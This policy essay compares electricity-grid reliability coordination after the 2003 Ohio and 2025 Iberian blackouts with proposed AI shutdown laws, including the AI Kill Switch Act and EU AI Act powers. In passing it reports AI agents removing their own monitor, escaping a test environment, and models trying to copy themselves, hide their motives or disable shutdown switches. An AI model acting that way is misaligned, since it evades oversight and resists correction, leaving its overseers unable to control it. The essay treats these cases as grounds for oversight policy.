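The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario and cut off 61,800 MW of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. The blackout began in northern Ohio, in the control area of the utility FirstEnergy. FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), while the utility to the south, American Electric Power (AEP), had a different coordinator, PJM.

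| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | Conditions are normal for a warm day | MISO's computer model of the grid stops giving usable results |
| 13:31 | A 597 MW generator on Lake Erie shuts down | FirstEnergy does not check which further failures it could survive |
| 14:14 | Voltages are falling | FirstEnergy's alarms stop working |
| 15:05 | A first major line fails | Neither FirstEnergy nor MISO notices |
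| 15:32 | A second line fails | AEP and PJM start planning relief for a third line, unaware of this failure |
| 15:41 | The third line fails | AEP tells FirstEnergy four minutes later |
| 15:46 | Smaller lines start to fail | The companies begin to realise that FirstEnergy's system is in danger |
| 16:06 | The Sammis-Star line fails | Failures now spread too fast for anyone to stop them |

All three major lines failed because they touched trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. The first line was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Just before that line failed, the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible faults. People therefore had an hour between the first line failure and the start of the cascade.

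FirstEnergy's operators were unaware of the danger for most of that hour. Their alarm software had stalled, and nothing warned them that it had. Automatic pages alerted the IT staff that two servers had failed. The IT staff restarted one at 15:08 but did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again. The operators first mentioned the missing alarms to the IT staff at 15:42.

Outsiders had better information than FirstEnergy's operators, whose equipment was still sending accurate readings to MISO and AEP. AEP telephoned twice about a line that had briefly disconnected at 14:27, and FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. The operator of a nearby nuclear plant called three times about voltage spikes. As late as 15:56, when PJM warned of an overload on Sammis-Star, FirstEnergy's staff thought AEP had lost some equipment.

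### A coordinator without a current picture

MISO should have noticed what FirstEnergy missed. Its model of the grid could predict which lines would overload if another one failed, but the model needed accurate data on which lines were already out of service. At 12:15 the data was wrong for one line in another utility's area. An analyst corrected it by about 13:00 but forgot to turn the model's automatic updates back on before going to lunch.

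Staff discovered the mistake at about 14:40, but the model failed again. A line near Dayton had gone out at 14:02, and because it was in PJM's region, MISO's model did not receive the change automatically. A MISO operator wrongly said the line was working, and nobody called PJM to check until about 15:30. The model produced its next good result at 15:41, just as FirstEnergy's third line failed. MISO did not learn of the 15:05 failure until that evening.

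The arrangements between the two coordinators were also weak. At 15:35, AEP asked PJM to relieve the third line by cancelling 350 MW of scheduled power sales. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 MW, so staff tried to confirm the number. The line failed at 15:41. Cancelling the sales would have achieved little anyway, because it normally takes at least half an hour and most of the power on that line was going to local customers.

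PJM and MISO had no joint procedure for when one of them saw a danger in the other's region. When PJM called MISO at 15:48, their figures for the load on Sammis-Star did not match, and they wondered whether the third line had come back into service.

### The load cut that nobody ordered

By about 15:46, the only way to avert the blackout would have been to cut off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron. That was 22% of the area's demand that afternoon, but 2.4% of what the blackout eventually cut off.

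The Task Force warns that 15:46 may already have been too late for the cut to work. Its investigators simulated a smaller, earlier cut. Disconnecting 1,000 MW before 15:41 would have reduced the load on the third line from 91% to 81% of its emergency rating. The line might still have hit the tree, but the simulation indicates that Sammis-Star would have stayed in service.

FirstEnergy had the authority to cut load, and industry rules required it to return its system to safety. MISO lacked the authority a coordinator was supposed to have, because FirstEnergy had not signed its agreement with transmission owners. The Task Force concluded that MISO should still have ordered FirstEnergy to act. That seems right in principle, but MISO could hardly have known how much to cut before its model recovered at 15:41.

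An order might also have been slow to take effect. FirstEnergy could disconnect only a few customers remotely and would have had to send staff out to switch off most of the rest. It had no adequate system for cutting demand automatically when voltage fell. Its operators had never dealt with a major disturbance or practised for one on a simulator.

Operators may also hesitate because they expect to be blamed. If an operator prevents a blackout by disconnecting a fifth of the demand around two cities, people will complain about the cut, and the operator can't easily prove it was needed. Rules that require the cut in defined conditions protect the grid and also protect the operator from blame.

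### From voluntary to mandatory rules

In 2003 the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, set the reliability rules and relied on peer pressure to enforce them. NERC found seven violations of its rules in the lead-up to the blackout but had no power to punish them. The Task Force recommended making the rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. It also called for better training and certification of operators (ACHR News, 2004) and for funding that would make NERC independent of the companies it oversees (Knowledge Problem, *Final Blackout Report Released Today*).

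After Congress changed the law in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) put NERC in charge of writing and enforcing the standards, subject to FERC's approval. The first 83 became binding in June 2007, with an initial maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day. Several standards now deal directly with what went wrong in Ohio.

| Problem in 2003 | What the standards now require |
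|---|---|
| MISO's authority over FirstEnergy was unclear | Companies must follow a coordinator's instructions unless doing so is physically impossible, unsafe, illegal or beyond what their equipment allows |
| FirstEnergy's alarms failed silently | A monitor must notify operators when the alarm software fails |
| MISO's model was out of use for hours | Coordinators must ensure that someone assesses the grid at least every 30 minutes |
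| PJM and MISO had different pictures of the danger | If coordinators disagree about whether there is an emergency, they must act as if there is one |
| Operators had little emergency training | Operators need certification, and those responsible for the most critical limits train on simulators |

The rule on disagreement is especially useful because it saves time. Two coordinators can spend ten minutes working out whose reading is correct, and in Ohio the Sammis-Star line failed 18 minutes after the coordinators first compared figures. The rule will occasionally lead to an unnecessary precaution.

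FERC has no authority over Canadian companies, and Canada's provinces regulate most of their own electricity supply. Most provinces have adopted NERC's standards under their own laws, and Ontario made compliance mandatory in 2002. The technical rules are therefore largely the same on both sides of the border, but they can take effect on different dates, and each side enforces them separately.

Ontario has its own reliability coordinator, which works with its American neighbours as an equal. Manitoba's reliability coordinator is MISO, which is based in Indiana. Manitoba utilities must follow MISO's instructions under agreements and Manitoba's own law. Governments that wanted an arrangement like Manitoba's for AI agents could each keep their own law if they adopted the same technical rules and recognised the same coordinator.

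### Spain and Portugal in April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW and took 16 hours to restore supply, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel led by two engineers from Austria and Hungary, whose grids the blackout had not affected. The panel published its final report in March 2026, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026).

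Spain has a single transmission operator, Red Eléctrica, so it had nothing like the confusion between MISO and PJM. ENTSO-E's presentation of the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), does not list a dispute over who could give orders among the causes. It does not discuss authority directly, but the events suggest that clear authority was not enough to prevent the blackout.

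The problem in Spain was excessive voltage. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the energy that builds up electric and magnetic fields in lines and equipment. If voltage rises too far, they disconnect to protect themselves and stop absorbing reactive power, so voltage rises further and more generators disconnect. Spain lost 355 MW of generation at 12:32:57, then 727 MW at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first of these losses, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. Operators in Ohio had about an hour to respond in 2003.

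Red Eléctrica had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power, but staff had to connect it manually. About 58% of the equipment's capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. Many solar and wind plants did not respond to voltage. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required and faced no financial penalty.

Automatic systems in Spain disconnected customers, a measure that might have prevented the blackout in Ohio. It could not stop Spain's overvoltage, because disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage further.

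The parties still disagree about who was to blame for the Iberian blackout. Red Eléctrica (2025) blamed generators that had not provided the required voltage control. The Spanish government's report also found planning failures and faulted Red Eléctrica, according to *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout* (Giorgi, 2025). *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (PV Tech) reports that Red Eléctrica again denied wrongdoing after the panel's final report. The panel left questions of liability to national authorities.

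When a failure takes 24 seconds, a coordinator has to use its authority beforehand, by setting equipment requirements and checking that companies meet them. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend a similar division of labour for AI in critical infrastructure. Machines would act alone within preset limits where people are too slow to prevent a cascade, and people would approve high-consequence steps such as restoring service.

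### Which agent fleets could have a coordinator

Blackouts support an argument about what a coordinating authority needs in order to work, but they are not evidence about how AI agents behave. Grids have the advantages of known members, shared measurements and common physical limits.

A grid coordinator knows every company that runs a large power station, and the stations cannot move. A company knows its own AI agents equally well, but nobody had a reliable list of the people running the agents on Moltbook.

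AEP could see trouble on FirstEnergy's lines because the two companies' computers exchanged readings automatically. Companies that run AI agents could likewise automatically exchange and compare their agents' logs, but this is uncommon. OpenAI and Hugging Face, for example, had no such exchange in July 2026.

Shared physical limits are the hardest feature of a grid to reproduce for agent fleets. Companies on a grid can agree in advance how much power a line can carry, and each has a selfish reason to respect that limit, because its own customers may lose power if the line fails. Companies whose agents trade on a marketplace can agree on spending limits, but these are chosen rather than set by physics. A company whose agents harm strangers may lose nothing itself, so it would need a contract or a law to give it a reason to obey.

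The best candidates are therefore fleets that share physical equipment. Suppose several companies use agents to charge electric cars in one district. The network operator knows who the companies are, meters their consumption and can calculate how much the local cables can carry. A purchasing marketplace could meet the first two of these conditions if its terms required registration and shared records. Agents that deal with strangers on the open internet meet none of these conditions.

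Even a suitable fleet would need an agreement about whom to cut off first. Utilities plan to rotate power cuts among customers who have done nothing wrong, and customers broadly accept this because the alternative is a larger blackout. A coordinator for AI agents might have to halt a hospital's scheduling agents because they share a login service with a faulty fleet. The hospital would want to know beforehand how long the halt could last, and would need staff who could schedule by hand.

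## Laws that would let a government order a shutdown

A reliability coordinator can order an electricity company to cut off customers, and the company normally has to obey. No US official has a similar power designed for AI. In the summer and autumn of 2026, members of Congress proposed several bills that would either create such a power or make companies build the means to shut down their own models.

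### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal is the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced on 23 July. It would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices.
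- It makes that system available to others, for example as a hosted service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

The French purchasing company would be exempt because it only uses a model. A start-up that spent $150 million on training but earns $50 million a year would also be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, so the companies covered could change without a new vote in Congress.

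Each company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. DHS, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, would also consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

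A company that broke these rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the larger fine would soon ruin it. One that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to pay for some time. The attorney general could also ask a federal court to intervene, which is probably a more serious threat to a company of that size.

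### Who gives the order, and on what grounds

The secretary of homeland security would give the order, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, which could be any of the following:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system's unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
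- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the power as covering systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill's text is broader, since only the second kind of incident requires any harm. The OpenAI agent that removed its own monitor in October 2026 would arguably qualify under the third kind, if it ran on a model the company sells. The main protection against overreaction is that an order must be proportionate. DHS might tell OpenAI to restrict what such an agent can edit, but it would struggle to justify shutting down ChatGPT.

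DHS could act only after an incident, not on a warning alone, so the low threshold for what counts as an incident is an advantage. If hiding from a monitor qualifies, officials could often step in before anyone gets hurt.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out a shutdown order itself, and DHS would get no direct access to its servers. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then have to verify compliance through an audit, the system's own data or an inspection. This check is sensible because a receiver can easily acknowledge a revocation that never reaches the gateways.

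The review process is weaker. The company has 48 hours after DHS issues an order to ask for reconsideration, and DHS then has five days to decide. The order stays in force meanwhile, so the model could be off for a week before the first review ends. If DHS doesn't answer in time, the request counts as refused. The official who gave the order also reviews it. The company can challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill gives no such right to customers who lose the service.

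The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the model. Congress could make each order lapse after seven days unless a court renews it, like the leases that limit an agent's permissions.

### Tests and unreleased models

The date on the draft bill does not support concerns, reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction" to the Hugging Face attack. The draft is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack and about a week before OpenAI disclosed its role.

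More seriously, the bill might not have covered that attack. It excludes events during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) or other structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. DHS could argue that the exception ended when the agents left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on the test's tasks. The bill also applies to companies that make their systems available to others, but most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

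Without the exception for testing, a laboratory would create a covered incident every time it found that its model resisted shutdown, and might stop testing for this. Congress could avoid discouraging such tests and still limit the exception to what happens inside the test environment. The law would also have to cover unreleased models, since a laboratory may run its most capable model internally for months before selling it.

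### Emergency buttons, standards and bans

The other proposals differ mainly in who decides.

| Proposal | What it would require | Who could order a stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | A kill switch for advanced models sold in the United States | The company that develops the model |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal guidelines for finding and controlling agents | Nobody new |
| Frontier Act | Audits and assessments of AI developers | The commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict development |
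| Draft by Senate negotiators | A duty of care for AI companies | The federal government, which could block unsafe models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | A new federal agency |

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, wrote the Senate's AI Emergency Button Act. It would let companies decide whether to use their shutdown switches, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). This keeps the decision away from politicians, but it would have changed little in July 2026. OpenAI could already stop its tests but took more than five hours after the 19 July alert to start. Requiring companies to stop within a set time would address that failure better than requiring them to have a switch.

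ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced a separate House bill with the same name on 24 September. He presented it as a way to keep humans in control of complex AI systems.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is meant to help organisations deal with unauthorised agents in their own systems. Its sponsors argue that most organisations cannot reliably tell how many such agents are running, who built them or what they can reach (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). Under the bill, NIST would write guidelines on tracking agents, verifying their builders and monitoring their actions. An organisation could use these to remove an outsider's agent from its network without waiting for a government order, but the guidelines would not stop the agent from running elsewhere.

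The Frontier Act covers the development stage, which the AI Kill Switch Act largely misses. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development work if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could therefore act before a model goes on sale and before any incident, but would have to justify the order with a prediction rather than a past event.

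### Where the bills stand

Kennedy tried to fast-track his bill on 16 September by asking for unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected that a broad mandate could affect AI throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause further delay. The Senate therefore never voted on the bill's merits.

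Under the House bill's thresholds, a small maker of prescription software would not have to build a switch, which partly answers Paul's question. But if the software runs on a large company's model, it could still stop working when DHS orders that model shut down.

The other bills had also made little progress by late September. The House was due to go into recess until after the November elections, and Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) described the chance of action before then as essentially gone. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the lack of consensus partly to Donald Trump's opposition to regulation. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by the time it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

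### California and the United Kingdom

California came closer to a shutdown law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down every copy they controlled of any model that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought regulating only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The same criticism applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, which uses a similar threshold, although DHS could lower it.

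Newsom's 2026 executive order sought advice from experts. An executive order can direct state agencies, but California would normally need a new statute before it could fine a company for refusing to shut down a model. Congress could also block such a statute. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws.

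In the UK, an amendment to add an AI kill switch to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill failed. Even without it, the bill as introduced in November 2025 would bring large data centres under regulation and let ministers direct regulated organisations to respond to cyber threats to national security. A minister could plausibly use this power to make a British data centre cut off agents that were attacking a hospital's computers.

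A separate emergency power could cover dangerous agents that do not threaten the security of any network, such as one that hides from its monitors or places ruinous orders. Without it, ministers might spend the first hours of an emergency asking lawyers whether they could act. However, a second power could overlap with the first and leave data centre operators unsure which rules apply. Neither power would do much about a model running on servers abroad.

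### What European law already allows

The EU can already force a model off its market, though not quickly. The four most relevant articles of the AI Act each give a role to a different party.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains the stop-button rule for high-risk systems. It gives control of the button to staff at the hospital or company using the system, not to government officials. Under Article 79, however, national authorities can order the company responsible for a system that presents a risk to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days.

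Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. These providers must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties make an emergency less likely, but they do not explicitly require the provider to be able to shut the model down.

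Article 93 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a shutdown order. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and can accept binding commitments instead. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This procedure suits a model that proves unsafe over several months, but is badly suited to stopping agents that are already breaking into a company's systems.

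All four articles have a limited reach when the agents run outside the EU.

| Provision | Who acts | Reach outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Staff overseeing a high-risk system | It still applies if the provider sells the system in the EU or the system's output is used there |
| Article 79 | National authorities | They can order a system off the EU market, but probably cannot stop its use elsewhere |
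| Article 55 | The model's provider | Its duties apply to models on the EU market, but safer models may also benefit users elsewhere |
| Article 93 | The European Commission | It can take a model off the EU market, but probably cannot stop the provider from serving customers elsewhere |

An order can stop a service in one country and leave it running elsewhere. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks and continued to offer it in other countries.

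The term "recall" also fits models poorly. The Act defines recalling an AI system as getting it returned, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A provider can do this with a model that runs on its own servers, but not with weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

### An American model, an Irish host and an Australian hospital

Suppose an American company makes a model and runs it on rented servers in Ireland. A hospital in Sydney uses the model to power 40 agents that find free beds, chase test results and reorder medicines. Several parties could order or carry out a stop, but they would not all stop the same thing.

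| Who could decide on a stop | Who would carry it out | Who would lose a service |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | Its own IT staff | The hospital's wards |
| Australia's home affairs minister, in a serious incident | The hospital | The hospital's wards |
| The American company | Its engineers | The hospital alone, or every customer |
| DHS, if the AI Kill Switch Act became law | The American company | The hospital alone, or every customer |
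| The European Commission | The American company | Customers in the EU, but probably not the hospital |
| Ireland's data protection regulator | The host or the American company | Customers whose data was involved |
| The Irish host, if its contract allows | Its own staff | Everyone who uses those servers |

If the 40 agents start cancelling operations by mistake, the hospital should stop them itself. It can revoke their access to patient records within minutes without affecting anyone else. If the hospital cannot or will not act, Australia's critical infrastructure law lets the minister direct a hospital with an intensive care unit to respond to some serious incidents. But Australia has little practical power over the American company, and none over the Irish servers.

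The situation is very different if the fault is in the model. Suppose DHS finds that the model has been hiding its actions from monitors in the United States, and orders a full shutdown at 3 pm on a Friday in December, when it is 8 pm in Dublin and 7 am on Saturday in Sydney. The order does not bind the Irish host, but the American company's engineers can switch off the model on the Irish servers remotely.

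The hospital then loses all 40 agents at the start of a weekend shift, though they have done nothing wrong. If it bought them from an Australian software firm, the American company may notify only that firm, where nobody may be at work. The bill requires DHS to consider the danger to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but US law defines this as infrastructure vital to the United States, so an Australian hospital would not count.

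DHS could avoid most of this harm with a narrower order. It could tell the company to disable the capability that caused the problem, or give customers six hours to switch to an earlier version. A delay would be reasonable if the model had concealed a small change to a file, but not if it was copying its own weights to unknown servers.

The Commission's power would probably not cover the hospital, because serving a customer in Sydney is not selling on the EU market. But EU data protection law applies because the model is hosted in Ireland, and the law covers companies that process personal data there, even for foreign customers. If the patients' records were being handled unlawfully, the Irish regulator could order the processing to stop. It has acted quickly over AI before. In August 2024 it went to Ireland's High Court over the use of Europeans' posts to train X's Grok model, and X agreed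 to suspend the practice. The regulator would have no obvious grounds to act under data protection law if the agents handled the records lawfully but ordered the wrong medicines.

### One fleet, one service or every copy

People who argue about a kill switch often mean different things by it. One meaning is stopping a single fleet, such as the Sydney hospital's 40 agents. The hospital can do this by revoking the agents' credentials, or the model provider can suspend one account. The AI Kill Switch Act allows for this kind of shutdown because it requires companies to be able to suspend individual accounts.

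Stopping one provider's service affects every customer who uses the model through that provider, but the model may still be running elsewhere. If the American company has licensed a cloud host to offer the same model under its own contracts, engineers at both companies may have to act. DHS could order the host to act only if the host also met the bill's conditions.

Stopping every copy would mean finding the downloaded, licensed and stolen ones as well. The AI Kill Switch Act does not attempt this, and even requires the company to preserve the weights for investigators. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further, with a proposed agency that would oversee the destruction of superintelligent systems, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. People who tried to evade the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Such penalties would deter a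 company with offices and shareholders but do little about an anonymous owner in a country without the same law.

The objection that copies are out of reach is decisive against proposals to shut down every copy of an AI system, but weak against proposals to stop a particular fleet. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and data centres, and "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that tracks agents, compared a universal switch to shutting down the internet. He recommends that IT teams control their own agents and keep other people's out. Both are right that reaching every copy is difficult, but a hospital or a model provider doesn't have to do that to stop a fleet that is doing harm through accounts the hospital or provider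 controls.

Semafor raises the harder possibility that a model might copy itself across the internet, hide its motives or disable the switch, and notes that models have already been caught trying all three. A law cannot prevent this by itself, but it can require companies to keep the switch on systems their models cannot reach and to know where every authorised copy is running. The second requirement would be useful even without rogue models. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI took nine days to find the last of its research models on its own computers.

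### Services that depend on the model

Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a shutdown could disrupt customers' work overnight, and could cause economic harm if officials used the power too readily or without clear standards. Small companies are especially exposed, because many rely on the same few models and cannot afford a second supplier.

Supporters can reply that outages, price changes and companies' own safety decisions already make models unavailable without a government order. A hospital needs a backup in all of these cases. The bill's option of moving work to an earlier version would help if that version does not have the same fault.

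A backup model is not enough if nobody has tested it. A customer could do this by switching off its main model for an hour on a quiet day and counting the tasks that staff or the backup failed to complete. Many organisations seem unprepared even to stop their own agents. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by Kiteworks, which sells data security products, 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

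### Who might misuse the power

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that the federal power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety.

The second fear is less convincing for this bill than for a general safety standard, because being able to switch a model off does not show that the model is safe. The fear of misuse deserves more attention. Almost any faulty agent pursues a goal that somebody did not intend, so a government that disliked a company could easily find an incident to use against it. The information companies give DHS would be exempt from freedom of information laws, which would make a weak case harder to expose.

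Lieu replies that the government needs "clear authority and process" before an emergency. This is a good argument, since officials without a defined power may improvise with a vaguer one. The bill's report to Congress and review in court offer some protection against misuse, but the report has no deadline and the court may take weeks. An independent panel that had to confirm each order within 24 hours would make misuse harder without delaying the initial stop.

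Leaving the switch to companies, as Kennedy proposes, would remove this danger, but a company may wait too long to shut its model down because it loses money for every hour the model is off.

### When governments disagree

Two governments could give a company orders that it cannot easily obey at the same time. In the hospital example, DHS would require the American company to preserve its records of what the model did, and some of those records would contain patients' details. If DHS also demanded copies, EU law would not automatically recognise the demand, because a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data is generally enforceable only under an international agreement. The company could keep the records unchanged in Ireland while the governments negotiated over who may read them.

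A conflict over the service itself would be harder to settle. If Australia wanted the model to keep running for its hospitals and the United States wanted it shut down, the United States would prevail, because its order binds the company that controls the model. The AI Kill Switch Act would give Australia no right to appeal. Australia could only ask the United States for an exception or make sure that its hospitals could manage without the model.

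Governments could agree in advance to try the narrowest effective stop first, and to warn one another before shutting down a service that hospitals or power companies in other countries use. The warning would need to reach someone who can act on it, even outside working hours.
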